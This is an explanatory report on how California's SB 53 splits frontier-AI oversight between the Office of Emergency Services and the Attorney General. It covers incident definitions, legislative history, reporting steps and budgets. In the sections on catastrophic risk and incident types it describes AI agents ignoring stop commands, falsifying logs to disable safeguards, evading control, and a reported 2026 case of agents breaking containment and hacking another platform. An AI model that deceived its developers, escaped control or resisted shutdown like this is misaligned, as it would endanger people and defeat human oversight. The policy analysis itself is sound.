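# How California divides the administration of SB 53 between the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General

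## What does SB 53 require, and which state offices carry it out?

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and most of it took effect on January 1, 2026. Companies that build such models must publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe and report certain safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES). Only the Attorney General, California's separately elected chief law officer, can sue a company for penalties.

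State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it made California the first state with a statute specifically for frontier AI, the industry's term for models at the leading edge of capability. The law does not require models to pass a safety test. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes the idea behind it: companies hold most of the technical expertise, so they design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and government bodies then check their claims.

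The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) gives SB 53's start date as January 1, 2026 but adds that some provisions take effect later. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) also states that the law "took effect this year". The later dates mostly concern the state's own work. OES and the Attorney General must produce annual reports beginning January 1, 2027, and the Department of Technology must complete its first review of the law's definitions by that date. A plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, takes effect only when the Legislature appropriates money for it.

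### Which developers the law covers

Coverage depends first on how much computation was used to train a model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. A foundation model learns from a broad data set, produces general output and adapts to many different tasks, as the models behind chatbots do. The European Union's AI Act sets its comparable threshold at 10^25 operations, ten times lower.

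The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the first run and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the company has a frontier model, even though neither stage alone would have exceeded the threshold.

A frontier developer is a person (which legally includes a company) who has trained such a model or begun to, and has used or intends to use that much computing power. The law can therefore cover a developer before its model is finished.

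The other threshold is revenue. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are entities under common control, so a laboratory inside a conglomerate counts the whole group's revenue, including revenue from outside AI.

Industry groups objected to the revenue test. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing late in the bill's passage, includes a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations. They argued that small companies can also build influential and risky models, and cited the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek as an example. They overstated the exclusion, because smaller frontier developers still have some duties, including reporting incidents. But they were partly right, because the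 penalty provision applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and hides an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under SB 53.

### What developers must do

Five duties matter for understanding the state's role.

| Duty | Who owes it | Where the information goes |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large frontier developers | The company's website |
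| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | The company's website |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | OES, or another suitable authority if life is in imminent danger |
| Send internal-use risk summaries | Large frontier developers | OES, in confidence |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements | All frontier developers, about catastrophic risk; large ones also about their own frameworks | No filing |

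The framework explains how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. It must address ten subjects, including the capability thresholds the company watches for, its use of outside evaluators, its security against theft of unreleased models, and its response to incidents. The company largely decides what to write about each subject. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, calls its version a Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail its plans, and its framework covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control of the AI system. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, so an ambitious framework exposes it to more legal risk than a modest one.

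Every frontier developer must publish transparency reports that give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A "system card", the technical report that many companies already issue with a new model, meets the requirement if it contains this information.

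Those reports accompany models that a company releases. Internal-use risk summaries cover models that a company uses internally, perhaps long before release or with no release planned. The reason, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, is that the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment. A large developer sends OES a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates in writing.

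The rule against false statements exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report dangers or violations.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Nearly every duty refers back to one definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to harm on a very large scale. The harm must reach one of two levels: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property worth over $1 billion damaged or lost. It must also arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of these things:

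- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, where the conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A risk must meet both the scale and conduct requirements to count as catastrophic under SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum lists them as if either were enough, which makes the law look much broader than it is. If a model carried out an unsupervised cyberattack with foreseeable damage of $200 million and no injuries, the conduct would qualify, but the risk would be too small. Several smaller attacks do not add up to a catastrophic risk either, because the harm has to come from a single incident.

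The act's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from information that a model outputs if that information is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. It excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, and from harm caused by a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

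### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The duty to report to OES depends on a second definition, "critical safety incident," which covers four kinds of incident. The examples are hypothetical.

1. **Weight theft or tampering with injury.** Someone accesses, modifies or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results. Weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts. If hackers steal them, use the copy to disrupt a hospital and a patient dies, the developer must report. If they steal the weights and nobody comes to harm, this category does not apply.
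2. **Realized catastrophe.** Harm results from the materialization of a catastrophic risk. A model acting without supervision destroys data and equipment worth $1.5 billion. Nobody has to die, because property loss on that scale is enough.
3. **Loss of control with injury.** Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury. An AI agent in a chemical plant ignores commands to stop, keeps changing the settings, and a worker suffers burns. One injured person suffices.
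4. **Deception of the developer.** A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside any evaluation meant to draw out such conduct, and the way it happens must show that catastrophic risk has materially risen. During ordinary work inside the company, a model falsifies its activity logs to hide that it is disabling the safeguards against weapons requests. No harm needs to follow.

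The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that late amendments narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to events that actually cause harm. Deception can qualify without causing harm, but the model has to deceive the developer, so deceiving a customer or a stranger does not count. Falsifying logs does not count either if it happens in a test that engineers built to provoke it. The episode must also show a materially higher risk of harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion, which requires a judgment about events that have not happened.

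The act also does not define "loss of control" or "deceptive techniques". For a realized catastrophe, the more natural reading is that the harm must reach the scale in the definition of catastrophic risk, though the text does not say so explicitly. The developer decides these questions first, since it must explain on OES's reporting form why the incident qualifies.

A model that escapes a test environment and breaks into another company's computers fits none of the four descriptions if it injures nobody, causes less than $1 billion in damage and does not deceive its own developer. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the state said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Newsom's administration has since recommended wider incident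 reporting, but the recommendation does not change the statute (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

SB 53's employee-protection chapter uses a slightly wider version of the definition. It covers incidents involving any foundation model, and it counts theft of model weights that leads to property damage or loss. This version helps determine which employees the law protects, while the narrower one determines what a company must report to OES.

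### Which office does what

SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires OES to provide a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents, and a confidential way for large developers to submit internal-use risk summaries. OES must review developers' incident reports and may review the public's. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's page on the OES website, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to one portal for both kinds of submission. The Attorney General receives reports from covered employees, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and is the only official who can bring a civil action for penalties. Both offices may pass incident and employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state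 agencies. The Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions that determine whom the act covers.

The Department has this job because a fixed compute threshold becomes less suitable over time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, concluded that any rule based on training compute would either cover a large number of models or need a higher threshold over time. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had the opposite concern, that as training becomes more efficient, a developer may need less computing power to build a model capable of catastrophic harm. These could both be true, in which case a threshold of 10^26 operations would cover many ordinary models and miss some dangerous ones.

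Each year the Department of Technology must consider whether to update the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer." It must take input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, and align with a federal definition where that is consistent with the law's purposes. It should also aim for definitions that developers can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. The Department then reports to the Legislature. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the definitions don't change until the Legislature adopts the updates.

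That list does not include "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident," so the Department's annual review does not have to cover the definition that the OpenAI case tested. In September 2026, Newsom issued an executive order directing the Government Operations Agency, the Department's parent body, to consult OES and advise him on that definition.

No single office is in charge of all of SB 53. Companies publish their frameworks and transparency reports on their own websites, and the act does not direct any agency to read or approve them or let any agency write rules about their contents. The only regulations the act authorizes are those OES may adopt to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of California's. The act also overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

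LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that OES lacks clear powers to make a company change its behavior, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. If a company follows its own framework, has a frightening incident anyway, and reports it truthfully and on time, OES must review the report and may pass it on, but SB 53 gives neither office an obvious way to make the company stop.

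## Why do incident reports go to an emergency agency?

The official analyses of SB 53 do not explain why incident reports go to OES, although those from September 2025 record the change that sent them there. For two months that summer, the bill directed the reports to the Attorney General. Amendments of September 5 made OES the recipient instead, one week before the Assembly passed the bill. The history of the bills shows which other arrangements California considered. It also counts against the most obvious explanation, that lawmakers wanted the reports to reach an agency that responds quickly.

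### The board that Newsom vetoed

Wiener's first plan, the 2024 bill SB 1047, would have created a new regulator, the Board of Frontier Models, within the Government Operations Agency. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the board would have issued guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, set standards for auditors and adopted regulations to update which models the law covered.

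SB 1047 was much stricter than SB 53. It would have applied to models that took 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed the ability to shut such a model down completely, and could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Outside auditors would have checked their compliance. The Attorney General could have sued for damages, injunctions, and penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat offenses.

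Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In the passages of his veto message that the committee quotes, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering how people used them. He also wanted a law based on evidence about what AI systems can do. He did not criticize the board in those passages, but neither the July nor the September version of SB 53 revived it.

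### What the California Report advised

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to study how the state should regulate frontier AI. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group. In June 2025 they published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, and Wiener based SB 53 on its recommendations.

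The experts recommended a system in which AI developers would have to report "adverse events", a term from medicine, and users could report them voluntarily. They wrote that governments monitoring other fields collect reports of medical complications, equipment malfunctions and near misses. They expected a similar system for AI to narrow the gap between what companies and governments know, and to help the two coordinate their response.

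This advice covers who should report, but not which office should receive the reports. Existing federal systems differ on this. NASA collects confidential reports of aviation incidents on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, while reports of vehicle defects go to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety. In July 2025, the committee described the Attorney General's reporting system as carrying out the experts' recommendation. In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote the same about the OES system. The recommendation is compatible with both systems, so it can't explain why the Legislature moved from one to the other.

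### The Attorney General's version

In a July 9, 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Wiener announced that large developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days. He called the bill "a work in progress".

This version gave almost all of the state's work to the Attorney General, who would have received reports from companies, the public and employees, and brought any lawsuit. The Attorney General could also have changed the definition of a covered developer by regulation, without a vote of the Legislature. But the definition had to stay focused on well-resourced developers at the frontier. If smaller developers turned out to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General could only propose a solution to the Legislature.

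A week later, on July 16, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection questioned whether the Attorney General was the right authority to respond quickly to an imminent threat. Wiener agreed to an amendment requiring a developer to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The full report would still go to the Attorney General within 15 days.

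The committee's other doubt was that only the Attorney General would see the reports, so officials who could act on a danger might not hear of it. Wiener therefore agreed to let the Attorney General share reports with the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government and state agencies, and to require an anonymized annual summary. SB 53 keeps these solutions, although OES now handles the incident reports. Neither doubt required sending the reports to a different office, because the Legislature had answered both while the Attorney General still received them.

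### What changed on September 5

The July version below includes the amendments Wiener accepted in committee on July 16. Before then, the bill had no audit provisions and left the penalty amounts blank.

| | July 2025 | September 5, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney General | OES |
| Who must report | Large developers, with revenue above $100 million | All frontier developers, whatever their revenue |
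| Who updates the definition of a covered developer | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030, with a summary to the Attorney General | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Unauthorized access to model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury |
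| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property damage | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Model deceives its developer outside a test | Reportable | Reportable only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Model first reaches a danger threshold set by its developer | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published on the company's website | Summarized for OES in confidence |

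The narrower list of incidents probably matters more than the change of recipient. Suppose an AI agent escapes its operator's control and destroys company records worth $5 million without hurting anyone. Under the July version, a large developer would have had to report that as a loss of control that damaged property. Under the September version it generally would not, because property damage alone counts only when a catastrophic risk materializes. The California Report valued information about near misses, but the September version excludes most of them. OES would therefore receive few reports about near misses, and so would the Attorney General under the same definitions.

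The amendments require some additional developers to report. A developer that passes the computing threshold but has revenue below $100 million would not have had to report in July. It now has to, but faces no civil penalty if it doesn't.

Between the July and September texts, the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million only for repeat violations that the developer committed knowingly and that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. A first violation of that kind already carried a maximum of $1 million. For minor mistakes, the maximum rose. Under the July text, a company that unknowingly published a document late, without endangering anyone, would have faced at most $10,000, and nothing if it corrected a first violation within 30 days of a notice. The September text drops the $10,000 limit and the correction period, and sets a maximum of $1 million for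 every violation, with the amount depending on severity. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations complained that a company could owe $1 million for a paperwork error, and they asked for at least 60 days to correct violations.

The change in rulemaking returned part of the vetoed board's work to the Government Operations Agency, because the Department of Technology is part of that agency. The board could have changed the law's coverage by regulation, but the Department can only recommend changes.

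The Attorney General lost other sources of information as well. Without audits, the office receives no audit summaries. The amendments also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so SB 53 does not protect an outside specialist who tests a company's models for dangerous behavior and reports the findings to the Attorney General.

### Possible reasons for choosing OES

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that many of the September changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. Its list of those changes includes the end of the Attorney General's rulemaking, the lower maximum penalty, the loss of audits and the narrower definition of incidents. It does not include the transfer of incident reports to OES. The list may be incomplete, but it is not evidence that companies asked for OES to receive the reports.

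The letters the committee reproduced don't support that idea either. Anthropic, which backed the bill, wrote only that companies would report incidents "to the state". The Chamber of Commerce and its allies considered quarterly summaries of internal risks unnecessary and warned that OES would have to protect the information from criminals and foreign adversaries.

The committee's reasoning contradicts the idea that incident reports go to OES because an emergency agency can act quickly. In July, the committee wrote that law enforcement could respond swiftly in ways that the Attorney General might not be able to. In September, it repeated the sentence but replaced the Attorney General with OES. The committee evidently did not expect OES to respond first to an AI emergency, and the 24-hour warning can go to an authority other than OES.

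Cost does not clearly explain the choice, because the transfer offered the state as a whole no obvious saving. The Attorney General heads the state's Department of Justice, which estimated that the earlier version would cost it about $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that, mainly for eight staff. The Department could not absorb the expense, according to the Senate's September floor analysis. That gave it a reason to welcome the transfer. But the Assembly's floor analysis estimated that OES's costs could be in the low millions of dollars a year, plus a potentially significant one-time expense to set up the reporting system. The Department of Justice would also still need money to bring cases.

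Three other explanations are plausible, but they are inferences:

- **Existing expertise.** OES already contained the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which coordinates the state's cybersecurity work and now runs the reporting portal. OES also handles homeland security. Once the amendments replaced public assessments of internal risks with confidential summaries, an office used to sensitive security information became a more natural recipient.
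- **Candor.** Companies might report more openly to an office that cannot sue them.
- **The Governor's role.** Wiener needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed his previous bill, and the amendments sent the reports to an office under that governor's control. The analyses do not say that Newsom requested this.

The best-supported explanation is that OES already had expertise in this area, since the Senate analysis lists the cybersecurity center among the relevant parts of existing law. However, the analysis does not connect the center to the choice of OES.

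The choice of OES may have gone unexplained because the amendments were made in haste. The committee noted that they had gone into print late the previous week and that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The Senate analysis describes OES as the recipient of incident reports but also reproduces an older statement from Wiener's office that names the Attorney General.

### Whom the two offices answer to

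The amendments made a different elected official, the Governor, responsible for incident reports. Section 8585 of the California Government Code places OES within the Governor's office. Under Section 8585.1, the Governor appoints its director, subject to Senate confirmation, and can dismiss the director at any time. The director coordinates the state's disaster response, emergency planning, recovery and homeland security, so AI incidents are a small addition to a broad job.

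Newsom appointed the current OES director, Caroline Thomas Jacobs, in March 2026. *Governor Newsom announces appointments 3.3.2026*, from the California Governor's Office, lists experience that suits parts of the work. She held several positions at OES between 2014 and 2019, including one coordinating data sharing at the State Threat Assessment Center, and then worked on wildfire and energy safety. She also spent eight years in Apple's retail service business. The announcement mentions no work on AI.

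Voters elect the Attorney General. The Governor can fill a vacancy in the post but cannot dismiss a sitting Attorney General, and so cannot protect an AI company from a lawsuit by removing the official who decides whether to sue. The Governor has much more influence over OES. Its director could interpret "critical safety incident" narrowly, or pass few reports to other offices, and keep the job as long as the Governor approved. Under the July version, voters who disliked how an incident was handled could have blamed one elected official. Now they have to work out whether the Governor's emergency agency or the Attorney General was at fault.

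California elected Democrats as both governor and attorney general on November 3, 2026. Xavier Becerra will succeed Newsom as governor in January 2027, and Kuang (2026), in *It's official*, considers it unlikely that the state will depart significantly from Newsom's policies. Attorney General Rob Bonta won a second term against the Republican Michael Gates, as the Daily Bruin reported in *Rob Bonta wins another term as California attorney general* (2026). The two offices will therefore still be held by the same party, which makes disagreements over what to pass on or whom to sue less likely.

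The handover comes in the month when the first annual reports start coming due. Bonta's office will report on a year he oversaw. Becerra will become responsible for how OES handled incidents under Newsom, and he can keep Thomas Jacobs as director or choose a new one.

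## What happens to a report that reaches the Office of Emergency Services?

OES must review every critical safety incident report that a developer files and produce an anonymized annual report covering the incidents it has reviewed. It may also pass reports to other parts of government. SB 53 otherwise lets OES decide what to do with a report. These rules are in section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, reproduced on the legal research site CounselStack, and deal mostly with how reports are submitted and who may read them.

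### How a developer files a report

The California Cybersecurity Integration Center, a unit of OES, runs one online portal for developers and the public. Cal OES states on the portal's page that both groups can submit reports confidentially. Section 22757.13 requires the reporting system to include four items:

1. the date of the incident;
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
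3. a "short and plain statement" describing it;
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

The four items required in a report do not include the model's name, the number of people hurt, whether the danger continues or what the developer has done about it. A sensible developer would put these facts in its description, but a two-sentence description could satisfy the requirement. OES could add questions to the form because the four items are a minimum, but it is less clear that a developer would break the law by leaving an extra question blank.

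The second item is the hardest to write. To report a loss of control, for example, a company has to explain that it lost control of the model, that someone was injured, and that the loss of control caused the injury. A company that doubts any of these has a reason not to file. Members of the public have to provide the same four items, although an outsider would rarely know whether a company was using a model internally.

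A developer has 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it, but SB 53 does not define "discovering." Suppose engineers notice on June 1 that an agent ignored a command, and learn on June 10 that it injured a customer's employee. The better reading is that the 15 days start on June 10, because nobody had discovered a critical safety incident before then. But this reading lets a company delay its deadline by investigating slowly, since the 15 days start when it finds out about an injury, even if it should have known earlier.

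A developer must report any critical safety incident involving one of its frontier models, wherever it happens. A factory or hospital that uses the model has no duty under SB 53 to report an incident or tell the developer about it. The developer may therefore learn of an injury late, or never, particularly if it released the model's weights for anyone to download and run.

Industry groups complained that the 15-day deadline was too rigid because a company may not know all the facts by then, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly's floor analysis of the September version. SB 53 partly addresses this by allowing the first report to be brief and letting a developer that learns more file an amended one.

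Amending a report is optional, so a company that reports one injured worker and later finds that there were twelve has no express duty to correct the number. The rule against materially false statements may not require a correction either, because it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

SB 53 also encourages developers to report incidents involving foundation models below the computing threshold, but doesn't require them to.

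### The 24-hour notice

A developer has a shorter deadline of 24 hours if it learns that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must report the incident to an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. SB 53 does not name specific agencies, but the appropriate one might be the local fire department for a chemical leak or the FBI for a continuing attack on a hospital's network.

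OES could be a suitable authority in some cases, but the developer doesn't have to choose it, and SB 53 doesn't require the authority that receives the warning to tell OES. OES could therefore learn of an AI emergency two weeks after another authority, such as the local fire department.

The 24-hour rule also applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Three of the four kinds require harm to have happened. The fourth, in which a model deceives its developer, can qualify before anyone is harmed. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights, and the company learns that they plan to use the copy against a hospital the next day. Nobody has been hurt, so the theft is not yet a critical safety incident and SB 53 does not require a warning. Any duty to call the police would have to come from another law.

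SB 53 leaves unclear whether the 24-hour notice replaces the 15-day report to OES or adds to it. The law makes the 15-day duty "subject to" the 24-hour paragraph, a phrase lawyers use when one rule should give way to another. The California Legislature's floor analysis treats the notice as a replacement. It says a developer reports within 15 days "unless" there is an imminent threat, in which case the developer reports to law enforcement within 24 hours. If that reading is right, OES might never receive a report about the most dangerous incidents.

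The act is better read as requiring both the 24-hour notice and the 15-day report. The two duties have different recipients and do not conflict. The 15-day duty covers "any" critical safety incident, and when Wiener accepted the 24-hour notice in July 2025, the full report was still due within 15 days. The act's findings, in AGORA's copy, describe incident reports as essential for keeping authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", and it would be odd to exempt the most urgent risks from that reporting. A cautious developer would do both, since the second report is one short form.

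### What OES must do with the report

SB 53 does not define "review". It sets no deadline or criteria, and it doesn't require OES to write a conclusion or reply to the company. An official could meet the requirement by reading a report the day it arrives or three months later.

OES also has no explicit duty to decide whether an event was a critical safety incident. In practice, it will have to decide whether to count doubtful cases that cautious developers report, because its annual report covers critical safety incidents rather than everything companies submit.

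Review is optional for reports from the public. The official analyses do not explain the difference, but the likely reason is volume, since anyone can use the portal and it could fill up with complaints about chatbots giving bad answers. If OES leaves these reports unread, however, it could miss incidents that developers have hidden or have not discovered, because public reports are one of the few ways it could hear about them.

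### A hypothetical incident, from discovery to review

In this invented example, a company with revenue above $500 million has trained a frontier model and uses it as an agent to run the cooling system in its own data center. At 10 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, the agent ignores commands to stop and overheats a pipe, which bursts and burns a technician. The company learns of the injury immediately and knows that the agent still controls pipes near other workers.

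This is a critical safety incident because loss of control of a frontier model caused bodily injury. It also poses an imminent risk of serious injury to the other workers, so the stronger reading is that both deadlines apply.

| Date | What happens | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, 10 a.m. | The company discovers the injury and the continuing danger | Both deadlines start to run |
| March 1, 11 a.m. | The company calls the city fire department | Notice to a suitable authority by 10 a.m. on March 2 |
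| March 1, 3 p.m. | Engineers disconnect the agent | Only what the company's own published framework commits it to |
| March 12 | The company files a report through the portal | A report to OES by March 16 |
| March 24 | The company learns that steam injured a second technician, and amends its report | Nothing, because amendments are optional |
| April 6 | An OES official reviews the report | Review, with no deadline |

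California law ordinarily leaves out the first day when counting a deadline, which is why the 15 days end on March 16.

The company could file a very short report. It could give the date and explain that loss of control of a frontier model caused bodily injury. It might describe the incident by stating that an agent managing a data center did not stop when commanded to and that a burst pipe burned a technician. It would also confirm that the incident involved internal use of the model. OES would know that something serious had happened, but not why the stop commands failed or whether the same fault could occur in the company's other systems.

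If the pipe had destroyed $5 million of equipment and hurt nobody, the company would not have had to report anything.

### The internal-use risk summaries

Internal-use risk summaries may become a steadier source of information for OES than incident reports, because they arrive on a schedule rather than only when something goes wrong. If a laboratory spent six months using an unreleased model to write its own software, the public would see no transparency report until the model's release, but OES could receive two summaries of the company's risk assessments in that time under the default three-month schedule.

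This duty gives OES important information about frontier AI, but *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a blog post published after the signing, goes too far in saying that it "suddenly makes Cal OES an important governing body for frontier AI". OES must review incident reports and report on incidents annually, and it may pass incident reports to other parts of government. None of these provisions covers the summaries, so OES could leave every summary unread without breaking these rules.

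The floor analysis makes the same distinction as the statute in its cost estimate, where OES would "receive" the summaries but "review" the incident reports. This choice of verbs may be accidental.

Companies also have wide discretion over what they send. SB 53 sets no length, format or level of detail, and OES has no right to the full assessment behind a summary. Companies also don't need OES's approval to depart from the three-month schedule.

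SB 53 requires a summary of any *assessment* of catastrophic risk from internal use. Cal OES's *End of Year Legislative Report 2025* (2025) describes the duty more broadly, as sending a summary of any such risk. Under the statute, a company that has made no assessment has no summary to send. A large developer can't easily avoid the duty this way, because its framework must address how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use, and it must follow the framework. But it largely decides how often and how thoroughly to assess a model.

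### Who can read the reports

OES must take "all necessary precautions" to protect reports about internal use from unauthorized access and to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The rule appears beside the provision on risk summaries, but its wording covers "any reports related to internal use", so it probably applies to some incident reports as well. That would give the fourth item on the form a practical purpose. The rule would cover the report on the burst pipe because the company was using its own model, but it would not cover a report that the same agent had burned a worker at a customer's factory.

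The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies had asked for "ironclad safeguards" for this information. SB 53 gives OES a strongly worded duty to protect it but does not specify technical measures, such as encrypting the files or recording who opens them. The summaries could be valuable to a thief because they may describe weaknesses in models that nobody outside the company has seen.

The California Public Records Act normally lets anyone ask to see a state agency's records. SB 53 exempts from the Act incident reports submitted to OES, reports of internal-use assessments and reports from covered employees. OES could therefore refuse a journalist's request for the data-center report, but the exemption does not by itself forbid the office from discussing incidents publicly.

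The exemption may not cover the 24-hour notice, because it applies to incident reports submitted to OES, and the company in the example notified a fire department. The Public Records Act's other exemptions would determine whether the department had to release its record of the call.

Keeping reports secret may make companies more candid, and publishing them could reveal how to exploit faults that nobody has fixed yet. But secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check OES's work. They can't request a report and compare it with what the office did, and the annual report will combine incidents and leave out the companies' names.

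### What OES cannot do

Section 22757.13 does not give OES the power to demand more information, inspect a company, order it to fix a problem or fine it. In the data-center example, an official could ask the company for the agent's activity logs, but SB 53 would not let OES compel the company to provide them. OES also could not send an engineer to examine the cooling system, or keep the agent offline until the company had found the fault. If the company had missed the March 16 deadline, only the Attorney General could have sued for a penalty.

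The reporting rules help the state monitor incidents, but to respond to them, OES depends on the company's cooperation or on another agency's powers. Newsom's signing message, which Cal OES reprints, therefore sounds optimistic when it says the law would strengthen California's ability to monitor, evaluate and respond to incidents, "empowering the state to act quickly".

The Governor has some of those powers. Under the California Emergency Services Act, he can proclaim a state of emergency in conditions of disaster or extreme peril to people and property. In October 2025, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have added landslides to the act's list of emergencies. He said the act already covers comparable events that it doesn't name. By the same reasoning, a disaster caused by an AI model could qualify. This power suits a catastrophe in progress, but it would be of little use to an official who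 reads that one technician was burned and suspects that the next failure will be worse.

In November 2026, Governor Newsom announced recommendations that would give the state more authority than SB 53 provides. The Government Operations Agency developed them in consultation with OES and outside experts. Companies would have to prepare verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models, and accept independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state would be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. OES's powers remain the same until the Legislature acts.

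### Staff and budget

The state's cost estimates for this work changed a good deal as the job of receiving incident reports moved from the Attorney General to OES. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) dates from August 2025, before the move. The Senate Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists Newsom's request for the 2026–27 budget, made after it.

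| Office and date | Work | Staff | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice, August 2025 estimate | Incident reports, investigations and enforcement | 8 | About $2 million |
| OES, September 2025 estimate | Incident reports and risk summaries | Not specified | Possibly low millions, plus one-time costs |
| OES, 2026–27 request | Incident reports and risk summaries | 2 | $618,000 |
| Department of Justice, 2026–27 request | Its remaining duties, including enforcement | 8 | $2.2 million, then $2.1 million |

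OES therefore asked for much less than the Assembly's estimate. Newsom's administration told the subcommittee's staff that late amendments had kept OES's costs out of the earlier fiscal analysis. The September floor analysis did include a figure, but it was too vague to plan a budget around.

The Department of Justice still requested eight positions after it was no longer responsible for handling incident reports. Either that work was a small part of its August estimate, or the department did not reduce its request when the work moved. Senate staff found the department's requests roughly consistent with earlier estimates.

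Newsom's budget proposed 1,914 positions and $3 billion for OES, so the two positions for SB 53 would make up about 0.1% of its workforce. By comparison, the same budget requested three positions and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for household pets during evacuations.

Two people could probably keep up with the paperwork. If ten large developers each sent a summary every three months, OES would receive 40 a year, fewer than one a week. The narrow definition of a critical safety incident should also keep the number of incident reports low. Judging what the reports mean is much harder. To decide whether a model's deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, an official would need to understand how the model works and how the company monitors it, but would have no right to see the logs. Two people would also struggle if a single event produced several reports at once,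 or if the public began to use the portal heavily.

They would have some help from others in the Cybersecurity Integration Center. The center also has to produce a guide to sharing information about AI and cybersecurity threats by January 1, 2027, and the budget requested two other positions for that work. The center has reported to lawmakers before, and Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* includes its report on cybersecurity in local schools.

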